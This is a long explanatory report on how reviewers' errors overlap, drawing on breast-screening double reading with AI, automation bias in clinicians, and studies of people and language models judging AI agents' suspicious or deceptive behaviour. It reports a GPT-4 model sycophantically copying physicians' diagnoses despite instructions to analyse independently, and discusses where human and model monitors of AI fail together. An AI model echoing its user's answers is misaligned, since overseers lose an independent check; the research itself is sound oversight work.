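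For cancers diagnosed later, the experts marked where the tumour would have been on the earlier image. Some of the 48 boxes that matched a cancer's location may therefore have surrounded tissue that looked normal to any human reader.

These numbers limit how much arbitration could have improved sensitivity. If the arbitrators had upheld the 24 warnings that marked only the cancer, overall sensitivity would have risen from 49.2% to 52.6%. If they had upheld all 48 that marked at least one cancer correctly, it would have risen to 55.9%. Either gain would be worthwhile, but sensitivity would still be well below the 65.4% that the person and AI had flagged between them.

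The arbitrators could not tell which warnings these were. The AI also flagged 3,124 healthy women whose cases went to arbitration, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them, so 96% of the 2,400 AI warnings they dismissed were false alarms. Accepting all 2,400 would have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each woman with cancer, compared with about four among the women recalled after arbitration.

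### Unrecognised cancers or unhelpful warnings?

The arbitrators may have dismissed correct warnings because they shared the first reader's blind spot. They came from the same professions and centres as the first readers, and in 24 cases they rejected a warning that marked only the cancer. Showing readers where to look can help them find a cancer they overlooked, but it helps much less if they see the marked area and judge it harmless.

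Reviewers in Aberdeen usually gave reasons of the second kind. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a different AI in live screening of 10,889 women. It flagged 1,345 women whom double reading had not recalled. Reviewers looked at each of them again and dismissed 1,290. In 53.6% of the dismissals, they noted no significant change since an earlier mammogram, and in 30.2% they thought the marked area had benign features. They reported seeing no lesion in only 2.4%, so they had usually found an explanation for what the AI had marked. The follow-up needed to show how often they were wrong is not yet available.

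Alternatively, the warnings may have given arbitrators too little to act on. Google's AI drew a box around a suspicious area but gave no reason or confidence level. It also averaged more false boxes per woman in the 93 overruled cases (1.27) than in women with cancer generally (0.52). Arbitrators may have found a correct box less convincing when it appeared beside an obviously wrong one.

Earlier mammograms may also have led arbitrators to discount the AI's warnings. Of the 93 women, 75% had one, compared with 51% of all women arbitrated after an AI reading. The AI did not use earlier images, so an arbitrator who saw that a mark had not changed in three years had a good reason to discount the warning. But the arbitrators said that earlier images affected their decision only slightly more often in these cases than in others, 66% of the time compared with 60%.

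Distrust is harder to measure. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI cases, but people who have just rejected a warning would probably rate it poorly anyway. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it flagged calcifications too readily.

Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI was the third reader, provides stronger evidence that the source of a warning matters. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that consensus meetings recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. Multiplying these rates gives about five cancers found per 1,000 lone radiologist warnings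 and ten per 1,000 lone AI warnings. The meetings acted on lone AI warnings a third as often, even though those warnings led to twice as many diagnoses per warning.

This suggests that radiologists required stronger evidence before they acted on an AI warning. The researchers also considered the possibility that cancers flagged only by AI had less obvious signs. If so, the radiologists at the meetings may have recalled the few women in whom they could see something suspicious, and recalling more women might have found few additional cancers.

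A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, provides a rough check. The AI sent 861 additional women to consensus meetings where reviewers could see its results. The reviewers recalled 149 of these women, a much larger share than in Sweden or Aberdeen.

| Warnings that only AI raised, or that double reading had not acted on | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 warnings |
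|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Aberdeen | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| Germany | 17.3% | 6.7% | 12 |

The German meetings recalled almost four times as large a share of these women as the Swedish meetings did, but found only slightly more cancers per warning. The studies used different AI systems and thresholds, so the comparison is loose. Still, it gives little reason to think that arbitrators could find many more cancers simply by trusting AI more.

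Arbitrators also dismiss correct warnings from human readers. When both readers in the London study were human, the arbitrators dismissed 59% of the interval and next-round cancers that either reader had flagged. With AI as the second reader, they dismissed 75%, though misplaced boxes may explain some of the difference. Arbitrators therefore seem to dismiss most of these warnings because the cancers are hard to recognise, and some because they distrust AI or the warnings are poorly presented. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show arbitrators identical marks and tell them that some came from AI and others from a colleague.

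AI warnings can still change people's minds. Four of the 11 cancers found through the extra review in Aberdeen had already been through ordinary arbitration without a recall, and reviewers reversed that decision after the AI's warning. In Germany's much larger PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI warned radiologists about images they had just cleared in 2,233 cases. They accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. These warnings were much rarer and more often correct than those in the other studies, partly because the AI could warn one radiologist about a cancer that the other might also have flagged.

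### Who can recognise a correct minority view?

The benefit of adding a different reviewer depends on two quantities:

extra errors caught = errors that only the new reviewer flags × share of those warnings that the arbitrator upholds

Comparisons of reviewers working alone measure only which errors each one catches, not whether a correct warning is accepted when reviewers disagree. An AI reader can have very different blind spots from a radiologist's and still add little if another radiologist has to confirm what it finds.

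The earlier example of the accountant, who misses few wrong figures but many faulty arguments, and the lawyer, who does the reverse, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that errors flagged by both go straight to correction, while an arbitrator settles the disagreements. The result depends on which errors the arbitrator can recognise:

| How disagreements are settled | Errors missed |
|---|---|
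| Either reviewer's warning is enough | 1.8% |
| The arbitrator recognises 95% of both types | 3.6% |
| The arbitrator is another accountant, who misses errors independently within each type | 9.1% |
| The arbitrator always agrees with the first accountant | 20% |

In the last row, the arbitrator always sides with the accountant when the two reviewers disagree, so the group misses exactly the errors that the accountant would have missed alone. The lawyer flags 95% of the faulty arguments, including most of those the accountant passes, but has no effect on the outcome.

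## What happens when reviewers see another answer first?

Two reviewers may miss the same error because it is hard to see, or because the second was reassured that the first had raised no objection. Reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors even when they can't see each other's answers. But the first reviewer's influence on the second comes from the workflow, so an organisation can reduce it by changing what each reviewer sees and when.

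To tell the two apart, we need some second reviewers who see the first answer and some who do not:

- effect of the cases = P(second misses | first missed, answer hidden) − P(second misses, answer hidden)
- effect of the workflow = P(second misses | first missed, answer shown) − P(second misses | first missed, answer hidden)

### One table, two explanations

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either another radiologist or a commercial AI. The second reader always saw the boxes that the first had drawn around suspicious areas, and then made the final decision. Counting each breast separately gives 1,760 double readings, 368 of them of a breast with cancer:

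| First reader | Second reader found the cancer | Second reader missed it | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer | 303 | 13 | 4% |
| Missed the cancer | 20 | 32 | 62% |

Both readers missed the cancer in 32 cases, five times as many as expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses (φ) was 0.61. Second readers also repeated 201 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (51%), but raised false alarms on only 55 of the 998 healthy breasts that first readers had cleared (6%).

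The numbers for cancers could arise solely because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose that 14% of the cancers are so faint that any reader misses them 78% of the time, and that readers miss only 2.5% of the others. A second reader who never saw the first one's marks would then miss 66% of the cancers the first missed and 5% of those the first found.

The first reader's influence alone could also produce miss rates of 61% and 4%. Suppose that all cancers are equally hard to detect and that a reader working alone misses 14% of them. Suppose also that when the first reader leaves no mark, second readers dismiss 55% of the cancers they would otherwise have flagged. They would then miss 61% of cancers. If a correct mark led them to catch 71% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed, they would miss 4%.

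If difficulty is the whole explanation, hiding the marks would not change the number of joint misses, but if influence is, it would cut them from about 9% of cancers to 2%. We can't tell from the table which explanation is closer to the truth, because every second reader saw the marks. The high φ is not entirely bad, because accepting correct marks helps second readers find more cancers even as it makes their misses more like the first reader's.

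### Does it matter who gave the first answer?

Sossavi and colleagues randomised whether the first reading came from AI or a radiologist and whether the second reader knew which. After adjustment for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.1 times as high when AI had read first as when a radiologist had. Second readers were thus more willing to overturn an AI's errors, mainly its false alarms, than a colleague's.

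This may be partly because the AI's errors were easier to recognise. Random assignment makes the two groups of cases similar, but AI and radiologists make different mistakes on them. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The AI also made more false alarms to begin with, so final accuracy was lower when it read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

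Telling second readers who had made the marks raised the rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. Sossavi and colleagues describe this rate as the share of first-reader errors that the second reader corrected, but the figures match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each, so they seem to be shares of all readings. In the full results, second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%. Disclosure also raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 42%. Because second readers were randomly assigned to receive the information, this is good evidence that what people know about an answer's source changes how they use it.

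Second readers dismissed 13 correct marks, all from the AI. If AI read first for about half of the cancers, those dismissals are about 7% of that half, enough to explain the gap in final sensitivity between 85.2% with AI first and 90.7% with a radiologist first. In six of the 13 cases, the second reader did not know that the mark came from AI, so distrust of the AI label cannot be the main reason for the dismissals. The false marks that often appeared alongside the correct ones may have mattered more.

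These radiologists read a test set with a high proportion of cancers, had no earlier mammograms to compare, and may have been more alert than usual. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to routine screening than their size.

### Hiding the first reading in ordinary screening

The closest study to the missing comparison for two human readers is *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, by Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues. It describes a programme in the southern Netherlands that switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month for two years from July 2009.

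| | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Screenings | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False positives | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% |

Second readers apparently flagged fewer women when they could see that a colleague had already cleared them. Blinding the second readers led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more detected cancers per thousand women, or about five more recalls for each additional cancer. The difference in cancers detected could be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity, which also accounts for interval cancers, was statistically significant.

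The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so most of its interval cancers were in women whom both readers had cleared. The sensitivities imply about 1.5 interval cancers per thousand women with blinded reading and 2.1 with unblinded reading. Chance or other differences between the months probably account for some of this gap of 0.6. If only 20 to 25% of interval cancers are visible in hindsight, blinding could have prevented at most 0.4 to 0.5 per thousand in the unblinded months. The study supports the view that blinding reduces joint misses, but its best estimate of the reduction is probably too high.

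### Early experiments with machine marks

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms was in use well before current AI. In a British trial of one such tool, ImageChecker, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the tool's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to the readers' sensitivity or specificity.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed the trial, which had the comparison that the Sossavi study lacks. Without the tool's marks, readers missed cancers in 741 of 2,994 decisions (25%), and 427 of those errors were on cancers that the tool also got wrong. The tool got about 16 of the 60 cancers wrong, so unaided readers erred in roughly 53% of decisions about those cancers and 14% of decisions about the others. These readers had not seen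 the tool's output, so the overlap in errors came from the cases themselves.

The marks then slightly increased the correlation between reader and tool, with φ rising from roughly 0.40 to 0.44. On cancers that the tool got wrong, readers' decisions became worse 89 times and better 73 times, which moved their miss rate to about 55%. On those it marked correctly, their decisions became worse 113 times and better 147 times, which moved their miss rate to about 13%. The effect of the cases is therefore about 29 percentage points and the effect of the workflow about 2.

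An earlier follow-up, using a test set in which the tool got 20 of 30 cancers wrong, suggested a much stronger influence. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) compared 20 readers who saw the tool's output with 19 others who did not:

| What the tool did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the tool | Recalled by readers without it |
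|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Without them, readers with the tool recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%. But the researchers had not assigned readers to the groups at random, and those with the tool also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly. They recalled slightly fewer healthy women too, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Still, the 21-point gap for unmarked cancers is over twice the 9-point gap for correctly marked ones, which suggests that the absence of marks misled some readers who had the tool.

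It was reasonable for readers to rely on the absence of marks. ImageChecker placed about two marks on an average case in one evaluation, so readers had learned that most marks were false alarms and that a case with none was probably normal. A reviewer who has worked with a sensitive but noisy checker for months may also come to rely on the absence of flags, and will then be least careful with the errors the checker misses.

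The small average effect in the original trial also hid differences between readers. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) estimated that the tool's marks raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 weaker readers on the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more detections. For the six best readers, the marks lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers, most of which the tool got wrong, or about 13 fewer detections. The analysis was exploratory, and the estimate for the six readers is imprecise (3 to 26 points). But it suggests that a tool may make the best readers, who are the most likely to catch what it misses, less likely to do so.

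Wrong advice has a larger effect when a system offers a verdict instead of marking places to look. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

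Part of this gap comes from correct suggestions helping the readers, but the size of that effect is unknown because nobody read without suggestions. Even so, hiding two readers' answers from each other doesn't make their errors independent if both see the same AI's answer. If the shared suggestion were the only link between two very experienced radiologists' errors, both would be wrong on about 3% of cases when the suggestion was right and about 30% when it was wrong.

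### Do trained doctors resist wrong advice from a chatbot?

More recent experiments use language models, which give reasons as well as answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

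Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. If the flawed advice did no harm in the three cases where it was correct, it lowered the reasoning score by about twice as much, or 28 points, in the other three. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used it.

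The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. This is still the relevant comparison for redundancy, because an organisation that counts a trained physician as a check on the model expects that physician to do well even when the model is wrong, and these physicians did much worse in that case.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study, found a similar pattern with a different kind of software. Clinicians made the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the system suggested it and in 40.0% when the system was wrong. Again, the cases the software got wrong may also have been harder for people, which could explain some of the gap.

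Evidence from working clinics is more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI that detects blood clots in the lungs, reports that radiologists' disagreement with the system fell sharply as they gained experience with it, then levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was right or stopped checking its answers, and the rate of disagreement alone can't distinguish between the two.

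*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. In this randomised trial, the chatbot assessed some patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier trying to identify those consultations from the doctors' notes did little better than guessing, so the chatbot did not visibly change how these doctors made decisions overall. But if a doctor followed a wrong assessment once in a hundred consultations, it would hardly affect this test, and a second opinion matters most in such cases.

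### A model can follow the person

People also influence models. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its conclusions with the physician's. In one group the model answered first, while in the other physicians wrote down their own answers and then pasted them into the chat with the case.

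The researchers later examined 58 of the cases, half from each group and matched by case description. The model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The model sometimes followed the physician even when explicitly instructed to disregard the earlier input.

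The sample is small (48% of 29 cases is 14, and 3% is one), and Everett and colleagues planned this analysis only after the trial, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The 3% figure is especially surprising because physicians in that group could read the model's list before writing their own, which should have increased the overlap. Everett and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human approval may encourage.

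An answer that repeats the physician's list seems to confirm it but adds little evidence that it is correct. Amoei and colleagues conclude that a clinician and a model whose errors are independent when they work apart may no longer make independent errors once they interact. A hospital that tests them by comparing their separate answers therefore does not learn how they will perform together.

The physicians scored higher on average when they saw the model's answers. They scored 75% without AI, 82% when it gave a second opinion and 85% when it answered first, though the last two figures did not differ significantly. On final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's answer first scored about nine points higher. The model alone scored around 87%, so physicians who moved towards its answers usually improved their own. But in 8% of the cases where the model answered second, physicians'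 scores on final diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw its answer. As a model improves, following it raises average accuracy, and a growing share of the remaining errors will be model errors that people accepted.

### Less effort when someone else is checking

People may also work less hard when they know that someone else will check the same material or already has. Psychologists call this social loafing. It can cancel the benefit of a second checker even if the checkers' errors do not become more correlated. For example, two people who each check an independently chosen 37% of a system's decisions together cover about 60%, the same as one person who checks 60% alone.

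*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people verified an automated system's decisions in a simulated chemical plant. Participants with a partner checked so much less that pairs together did not check significantly more decisions than individuals did.

In that experiment, the partners worked at the same time. Double reading is sequential, so Cymek ran two experiments with images that imitated mammograms. In each, people searched the images for rare targets, about 20 of them alone and 40 in pairs, as first or second inspector. Neither member of a pair reduced their effort when the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors spent significantly less time on the images than the first inspectors.

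Although second inspectors searched for less time, they found about as many targets as first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone. The marks may have saved second inspectors the time of finding the same targets again. But both experiments took place in a laboratory and were large enough to detect only large differences between groups.

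How good the first checker seems to be also matters. Cymek cites a study of document checking in which the second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first checker, but not after a less reliable one. In other experiments, people looked for defects in images of a copper component. Telling some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced did not change how many defects they found, perhaps because they could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the defects.

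People may also put less effort into reviewing a model that is usually right, but these experiments varied the reliability of human colleagues, not of AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer may work hard, judge the AI's reliability correctly and still combine its answer badly with their own. Suppose a radiologist sees a mark whose shape favours "harmless" by odds of 3 to 1, and a change since the last mammogram that favours cancer by 5 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and cancer was as likely as not beforehand, the combined odds are 5 to 3 in favour of cancer. An AI that uses only the shape then reports odds of 3 to 1 for "harmless". Its answer adds no evidence, because the radiologist has already taken the shape into account. But a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence arrives at 9 to 5 in favour of "harmless" and clears the woman.

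Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when it makes AI assistance harmful. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β the weight the person gives the AI's answer, where 1 is full trust. For someone who ignores the overlap, a more capable AI can lower accuracy when

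λ > 1 − β/2

A person who fully trusts the AI can do worse on average with it than without it once they already have more than half of its evidence. If they trust it halfway, the overlap has to exceed three quarters. A more capable AI expresses the shared evidence more strongly, so counting that evidence twice does more damage. Someone who correctly allowed for the overlap and weighted the AI properly would never do worse on average with its help.

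Real users seem to give AI too little weight. Kong and colleagues applied their model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a smaller AI model. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone did better than people using it. People and the AI shared too little evidence for the study to measure how well people allowed for the overlap.

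*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight in a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. At a conference summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and worsened performance when the AI was unsure.

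People who generally give AI too little weight can still follow it when it is wrong. Even a little weight on the AI's answer is enough to change a close decision, and reviewers who have missed an error may have no evidence of their own to contradict an AI output that reports no problem. More trust would not always help. In Kong and colleagues' model, low trust partly protects people who count shared evidence twice, so persuading them to rely more on an AI that uses the same evidence as they do could make their decisions worse.

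## Do the findings hold for AI-written text, code and agent behaviour?

The main finding holds. When people and language models judge the same text or the same agent's behaviour, they get the same cases wrong more often than chance would predict, and two models usually share more errors than a person and a model do. Unlike radiologists' readings, which do not change tumours, reviews of AI output can change the errors that later reviewers see. Developers train models on reviewers' approval, which can leave a model with mostly the errors that reviewers accept.

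### Nearly 4,000 safety judgements

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on 3,957 items from eight datasets. On some items, they judged whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Others were factual questions, logic puzzles or choices between two chatbot replies. The people were 416 online workers. Each item went to a committee of three, who answered separately, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

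| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committee and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of items, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors were independent. On the items held back for testing, the error correlation (φ) was 0.41 between the committee and either model, and 0.60 between the two models. These values are higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 estimated for radiologists on visible cancers, but they are not directly comparable because φ here covers every wrong answer, including false alarms, while the screening figures covered only missed cancers.

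People were still more useful partners for a model than another model was. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either partner gave it would have been right on 78% to 79% of the test items with a human committee and one model, and on 75% with the two models. The committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

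The overlap varies a good deal by task. The published accuracies on the test items give a separate φ for each:

| Task | Committee wrong | Sonnet wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the robot carry out this task? | 15% | 22% | 12% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Is this message deceptive? | 53% | 53% | 39% | 28% | 0.41 |
| Factual questions that need a web search | 20% | 19% | 9% | 4% | 0.33 |
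| Which reply did the user prefer? | 54% | 47% | 30% | 25% | 0.18 |
| Is this agent's behaviour suspicious? | 39% | 31% | 15% | 12% | 0.1 |

The last row is based on only 106 items. The first row is the most worrying for anyone planning layered review, because both reviewers were fairly accurate but were wrong together 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

### How much of the overlap is real?

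Wrong reference answers can inflate φ in the same way as invisible tumours, because a committee and a model that both give the right answer are counted as making a joint error. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets only if at least 90% of the reference answers were correct. Suppose 10% were wrong, and the committee and Sonnet were both marked wrong on every one of those items. Without them, joint errors would fall from 22% to 13%, and φ across all the remaining items would be 0.24 instead of 0.39. That is an extreme case, but the researchers did find doubtful labels. In one, the correct response is for the robot to refuse to slice a potato "without guidance". Another seems to record whether an agent's hidden task succeeded, when the question was whether the agent behaved suspiciously.

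Guessing, by contrast, lowers φ, because a reviewer who answers at random makes errors unrelated to anyone else's. A low φ may therefore come from a weak reviewer rather than one with different knowledge.

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and dropped several on which a model was nearly perfect. One was finding backdoors (deliberately hidden weaknesses) in code, where the model scored 95.8%. Their results therefore come from difficult judgements and provide little evidence about code review.

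### Help from a model, and choosing whom to trust

Shi and colleagues also collected answers from people who had AI help. In one version, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers.

Average accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But on the items Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its candidates. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. Accuracy rose on the items the models got right, which offset these losses in the average.

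Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the choice between replies.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited the groups in separate rounds, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The assistants also had no web search on the factual tasks, while the comparison models did, which probably explains part of the fall. Still, the direction of the change matches the automation bias in the medical experiments.

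An earlier study by some of the same researchers found less harm. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. So people mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions, with little sign that they became better at catching the model's errors.

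Shi and colleagues also found no reliable way to choose between a committee's answer and a model's. They tested rules that compare the two sides' confidence, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. One rule kept the model's answer whenever the two sides were equally consistent. It discarded 39 correct human refusals of unsafe robot tasks because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked. Screening programmes lose correct warnings in arbitration for a similar reason, since somebody has to recognise which of two conflicting answers is right.

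### Several people judging the same output

We can see how far people share errors with one another by comparing Shi and colleagues' committees with single raters. On the robot tasks, one rater was right 82.9% of the time and a committee of three 84.7%, so adding two people removed about a tenth of the errors. If the raters' errors were independent, a majority of three would have been right 92% of the time, which would have removed more than half of them.

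On the agent transcripts, a single rater was right 56% of the time and a committee of three about 61%, close to the 59% that independent errors would give. Neither this result nor the one on robot tasks is firm, because only 11 people rated the robot tasks without help, disputed labels would make all three raters wrong together, and there were few transcripts.

Experts reviewing text seem to disagree more. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists checked criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Models wrote some of the criticisms, and the journals' human reviewers wrote the rest. Two scientists independently checked 908 of them and agreed on whether the criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases.

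That level of agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the criticisms were correct. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, the published agreement statistics imply that each rejected about 11% and that both rejected only about 4%, so when one rejected a criticism, the other did so only 36% of the time. No answer key exists, so the lone rejections could be errors that the other scientist missed or false alarms. A second scientist is very valuable if they are missed errors, but mainly adds work for an arbitrator if they are false alarms.

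These data support a correlation between people's errors on some judgements about AI behaviour. They do not provide a value of φ for code review, because none of them come from several engineers reviewing the same AI-written program.

### What other comparisons measure

Overlap studies outside radiology use several similar-looking statistics. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 lay participants and four models to tell real photographs from AI-made versions. The photographs were of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts. They recorded whether each reviewer was right about each image and correlated the results, which for right-or-wrong answers is the same as calculating φ.

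The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. 38.8% of the fakes got past all four models, compared with the 9.9% expected if their misses were independent. The best model alone missed 42.2%, so adding the other three caught only about three more fakes in every hundred.

Some of the independence between people and models in this study probably came from people guessing. They flagged 48.5% of the images from the most convincing generator, but also 35.8% of the real photographs. In other cases, they used knowledge that the models did not apply. All four models judged a fake image of burnt toast on a plate with fresh tomatoes to be real, while one participant pointed out that nobody would serve burnt food that way. Most people and most models were both wrong on 15.2% of images.

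Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured whether reviewers made the same criticism of a paper. They paired criticisms from different reviewers and counted the pairs in which both reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper.

| Source | Measure | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Correlation between errors (committees of three people) | – | 0.41 | 0.60 |
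| Tan and colleagues | Correlation between correct answers | – | 0.26–0.34 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | Share of paired criticisms that match | 3% | 5% | 21% |

The last row exaggerates the difference between people and models because the AI reviewers made fewer criticisms. They could make at most five and averaged about four, while the human reviewers averaged about nine. If two reviewers give identical lists of four separate criticisms, 25% of the pairs of criticisms, one from each list, will match. With nine criticisms, only 11% will. Matching criticisms also aren't necessarily shared errors, since both reviewers may have noticed a real flaw.

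The share of one human reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also makes is a more useful figure for planning. It was 25.8% for a second human, 27.1% for a single AI reviewer and 46.3% for three AI reviewers together. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% were ones no human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for studies of microbes and cancer, where models named similar limitations to one another and experts named different ones.

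Groups that combined physicians with language models also diagnosed written medical cases better than groups of either alone, according to *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 2,133 cases and used 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, along with lists from five models. The researchers attributed the result to physicians and models making different errors.

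### Why models often approve each other's mistakes

An AI reviewer is most likely to pass another model's error if it would have given the same wrong answer itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

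This measure predicts which answers an AI judge will approve when it has no answer key. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The measure does not show how often two models are wrong together, since they could rarely err on the same question and still give identical answers whenever they did.

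More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA calculates observed agreement from the probability that each model gives to each option. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same average accuracy would reach. A score of 0 therefore means that the models agree no more than independent models would. Unlike φ, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

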